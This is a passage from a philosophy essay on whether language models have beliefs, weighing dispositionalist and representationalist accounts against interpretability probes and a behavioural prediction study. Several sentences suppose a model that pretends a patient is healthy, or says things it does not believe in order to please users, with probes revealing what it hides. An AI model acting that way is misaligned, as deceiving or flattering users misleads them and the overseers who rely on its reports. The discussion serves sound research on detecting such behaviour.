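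One of Schwitzgebel's examples is Ellen, who learned Spanish at school and sincerely says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. But she correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun when the anarchist is a man. Schwitzgebel writes that "once all the relevant dispositions have been made clear, the case is closed," and he doesn't think there is a hidden fact about what Ellen really believes.

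If Ellen were a language model, though, someone might have to look inside her to see all her dispositions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin without writing "Texas", it seems to exercise a cognitive disposition. Schouten and colleagues may have been testing such a disposition when they weakened the truth mark on a premise and the model became less confident of the conclusion. A dispositionalist who counts such tendencies can treat these experiments as direct evidence about the dispositions that make up a belief, as well as evidence about what underlies them. Both sides could then use much of the evidence that seemed to favour representationalism.

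This move may let in dispositions that are not superficial. A model runs each token through dozens of layers, and each layer tends to turn some activations into others. If all these tendencies counted as cognitive dispositions, the profile of a belief would include the entire computation. Two models that would say and do the same things in every situation could then differ in what they believed because they used different algorithms, which a superficialist wants to deny.

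A dispositionalist therefore has to say which inner steps count. One option is to count only the reasoning that the model writes out, but people draw many conclusions without putting them into words, and Schwitzgebel counts those. Another is to count whatever the model is ready to put into words, which Gurnee and colleagues tried to measure with their J-lens. This would fit the idea of a surface quite well, since people could usually learn about such states by asking. But Dawlah and colleagues found that the part of the activations that the J-lens reads contains little information about who did what to whom. A surface that included "doctor", "treats" and "lawyer" but not who treated whom would not be enough to state what the model believes.

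The best option is probably to count an inner step as an inference only because of its effects on the model's later answers and actions. The step from Dallas to Texas counts because it would also affect the model's answers about Dallas's governor or its state taxes. A step that affected only the choice between "a" and "an" wouldn't count. Looking inside the model is then like X-raying a bridge to find out how much weight it can carry. The X-ray may be much better evidence than driving lorries across, but the bridge's strength still consists in what it can carry. This approach keeps the account superficial, but it gives up the idea that cognitive dispositions provide a third, independent part of the profile.

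The contrast between dispositions and inner structure may be less sharp than premise 4 assumes. Crane points out that physicists describe even basic properties, such as electric charge, by what they make things do, and he takes seriously the idea that dispositions might go "all the way down". Something like this is true of a language model described as a computation, since a weight matters only for what it does to its inputs. The electrical states of a chip may be a different matter, but no one thinks those are beliefs. So the base that representationalists want to identify with belief is itself a collection of tendencies to turn inputs into outputs. The disagreement is then about whether belief belongs to the dispositions of the whole system or to those of its parts.

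### Predicting models from the outside

Inner states might still matter by explaining more than dispositions do. For comparison, a September 2026 study by Smolin and Wilder uses no internal evidence to assess whether models have beliefs. It starts from interpretationism, a close relative of dispositionalism. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder ask only how well the predictions work, without claiming that interpretationism is right.

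For each case, such as a patient who may have kidney disease, they suppose that the model has a degree of belief $z$ between 0 and 1. They then suppose that its chance of making a given decision $j$, such as ordering a test, depends on $z$ as follows:

$$\operatorname{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(z) = \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

They estimate $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ from other cases and require $\beta_j$ to be positive, so that a stronger belief that the patient is ill always makes the model more likely to order a test. With invented values of 2.8 for $\alpha_j$ and 2 for $\beta_j$, a model with a degree of belief of 0.5 would order the test about 94 per cent of the time, and one with a degree of belief of 0.1 about 17 per cent of the time. At a degree of belief of about 0.2, the model would be equally likely to order the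 test or not.

The restriction matters because a single number could in principle encode any behaviour if the rule for reading it were complicated enough. Smolin and Wilder found that the simple rule was sufficient, since predictions did not improve when they allowed the model two hidden numbers for each case or a more flexible curve.

They also checked whether models switched to acting at the right degree of belief. They told models to act if the probability was at least 20 per cent, or offered a bet that won four points or lost one, or said that missing a case was four times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who cares only about the average result should have the same 20 per cent threshold in all three versions. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the decision was a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the best of the three models they compared in detail, came closest to the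 right threshold, and its threshold varied little with the wording.

Smolin and Wilder could also measure the belief in the most capable models by asking once for a probability. That single answer gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive success they got from using the other answers together. So in ordinary circumstances internal evidence may not add much to predictions of what these models will do, since asking them works nearly as well as any other external method.

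A representationalist can reply that predicting a model's answers doesn't explain them. If one number predicts so many different answers, the natural explanation is that the model computes something like that number and uses it each time. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the study doesn't establish it. The models answered each question separately, so no single activation could have produced all the answers to a case. The answers shared only the weights and the description of the case, and a model could answer consistently by working out each answer afresh from the same facts. In discussing weaker models, Smolin and Wilder caution that a model may answer without first reproducing a probability and then applying a rule to it.

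In their experiment on reasoning, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about each case several times and gave a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers that follow the same reasoning share activations because the model processes the same text. Researchers could probe those activations for a state that matches the shared degree of belief, then alter that state to see whether the probability and the decisions change together.

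It would also be possible to test directly whether internal evidence improves the predictions. If $s$ is the score that a truth probe gives to "this patient has kidney disease", one could add it to the formula:

$$\operatorname{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z, s) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z) + \gamma_j s$$

If $\gamma_j$ were large, the probe would carry information about what the model was going to do beyond what its other answers had revealed, whereas a value close to zero would mean that the probe added almost nothing. The test would be most interesting when a model's answers are misleading. If a model consistently pretended to think a patient was healthy, its answers would predict its other pretences very well, and $z$ would describe the pretence. A probe might reveal that the model would answer differently once it stopped pretending, as some probes seem to reveal knowledge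 that a model doesn't express.

All this would give researchers good reasons to look inside models, and sometimes to trust what they find there over the model's answers. But better predictions support only a claim about the model's dispositions, including those it hasn't yet shown. A dispositionalist can accept a large $\gamma_j$ as readily as a representationalist can. To reach premise 4, one would need a further reason to identify a belief with the best evidence for it.

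### Keeping both theories

Several philosophers would prefer not to choose between the two views. Curry, for example, separates everyday beliefs from the inner states that cognitive scientists study. In a comment on *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, he said he would keep this distinction even if representationalists were entirely right about the mind's architecture. Premise 4 could then be true of the inner states but false of everyday beliefs.

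Schwitzgebel answered that he was glad representationalists were studying the architecture but wished they wouldn't call it "belief", because philosophers who use one word for both the architecture and the dispositions will misunderstand each other. Models raise a more practical difficulty. If a model's activations represent a drug as dangerous but the model still recommends it, a hospital will want to know whether the model believes the drug is dangerous. Curry can say that it does in one sense but not in the other, and this may well be true. The hospital would still need to know which sense bears on whether to trust the model. That depends on how the two states are connected, which the distinction doesn't explain.

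Goldstein and Levinstein observe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that nearly every theory explains belief and desire by some combination of inner representations and dispositions to act, so they look for both in language models. They are confident that the models have inner representations. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Goldstein and Levinstein are undecided about whether language models have the right dispositions to act. Models that write software now make long plans and revise them when something fails, but users set their goals, and many of these systems begin each session with no memory of the last.

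Goldstein and Levinstein call instability "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, because a small change in a question can change the answer. They suggest that each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs, or that a model might pursue a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, by saying things it doesn't believe. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the threat is smaller for the best models, at least for the kinds of judgement they tested. The preceding reasoning did affect the models' answers, which gives some support to the idea that beliefs can belong to a particular conversation, but answers from one line of reasoning usually still helped to predict answers from another.

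A model could pass both halves of a double test for unrelated reasons. It might represent the state of a board and be disposed to make good moves, even though the moves come from a process that doesn't use the representation. Goldstein and Levinstein reduce this problem by requiring representations to affect behaviour, but a representation could affect some behaviour without being responsible for the whole pattern of dispositions that makes up a belief. The test also doesn't settle cases where a model passes only one half, which are the cases where representationalists and dispositionalists disagree. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier for representationalists, because researchers have perfect access to a model's internals. But that access is to numerical values, and the disputes over what truth probes detect show that researchers are far from having perfect access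 to what those values represent.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini look for a conclusion that holds whichever theory of belief is right, although psychofunctionalism remains the main exception. Their main examples are the language agents that live in Smallville, a simulated town. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. A dispositionalist can cite this behaviour as evidence of belief, and a representationalist can cite the English sentences in the agent's memory.

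This agreement is partly a product of the agents' design. The programmers gave the agents a file of memories and made sure that the program consulted it, so it isn't surprising that the agents satisfy theories modelled on consulting stored beliefs. Nobody designed a bare language model to consult a truth direction in this way. A sentence in the file is also not enough by itself for belief. If the file says that the party is at five, but the language model that reads it keeps telling guests to come at seven, it is doubtful that the agent believes the party is at five. The sentence's effect depends on the dispositions of the model that reads it, and the theories disagree about those dispositions.

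Chalmers's 2025 proposal, propositional interpretability, is the most ambitious of these attempts. He wants researchers to interpret both the mechanisms and the behaviour of AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to stop. One of his goals is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. Someone could use the record without first deciding whether a belief is an inner state or a pattern of dispositions, since evidence of either could justify an entry.

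Friedman and Duede's doubts about mapping inner directions onto beliefs and desires apply to this proposal too. Even with better methods, researchers would need a rule for what belongs in the log. A model that has read about the beer in Cynthia's fridge seems to have countless beliefs about it, and there need not be a separate activation for each. Researchers would also have to decide what to do when an entry conflicts with what the model says and does. If they always correct the entry, the log summarizes the model's dispositions, with some internal evidence behind it. If they sometimes keep an entry that conflicts with all the model's actual and possible behaviour, they have sided with the representationalists, and they could not use the log to check whether they were right.
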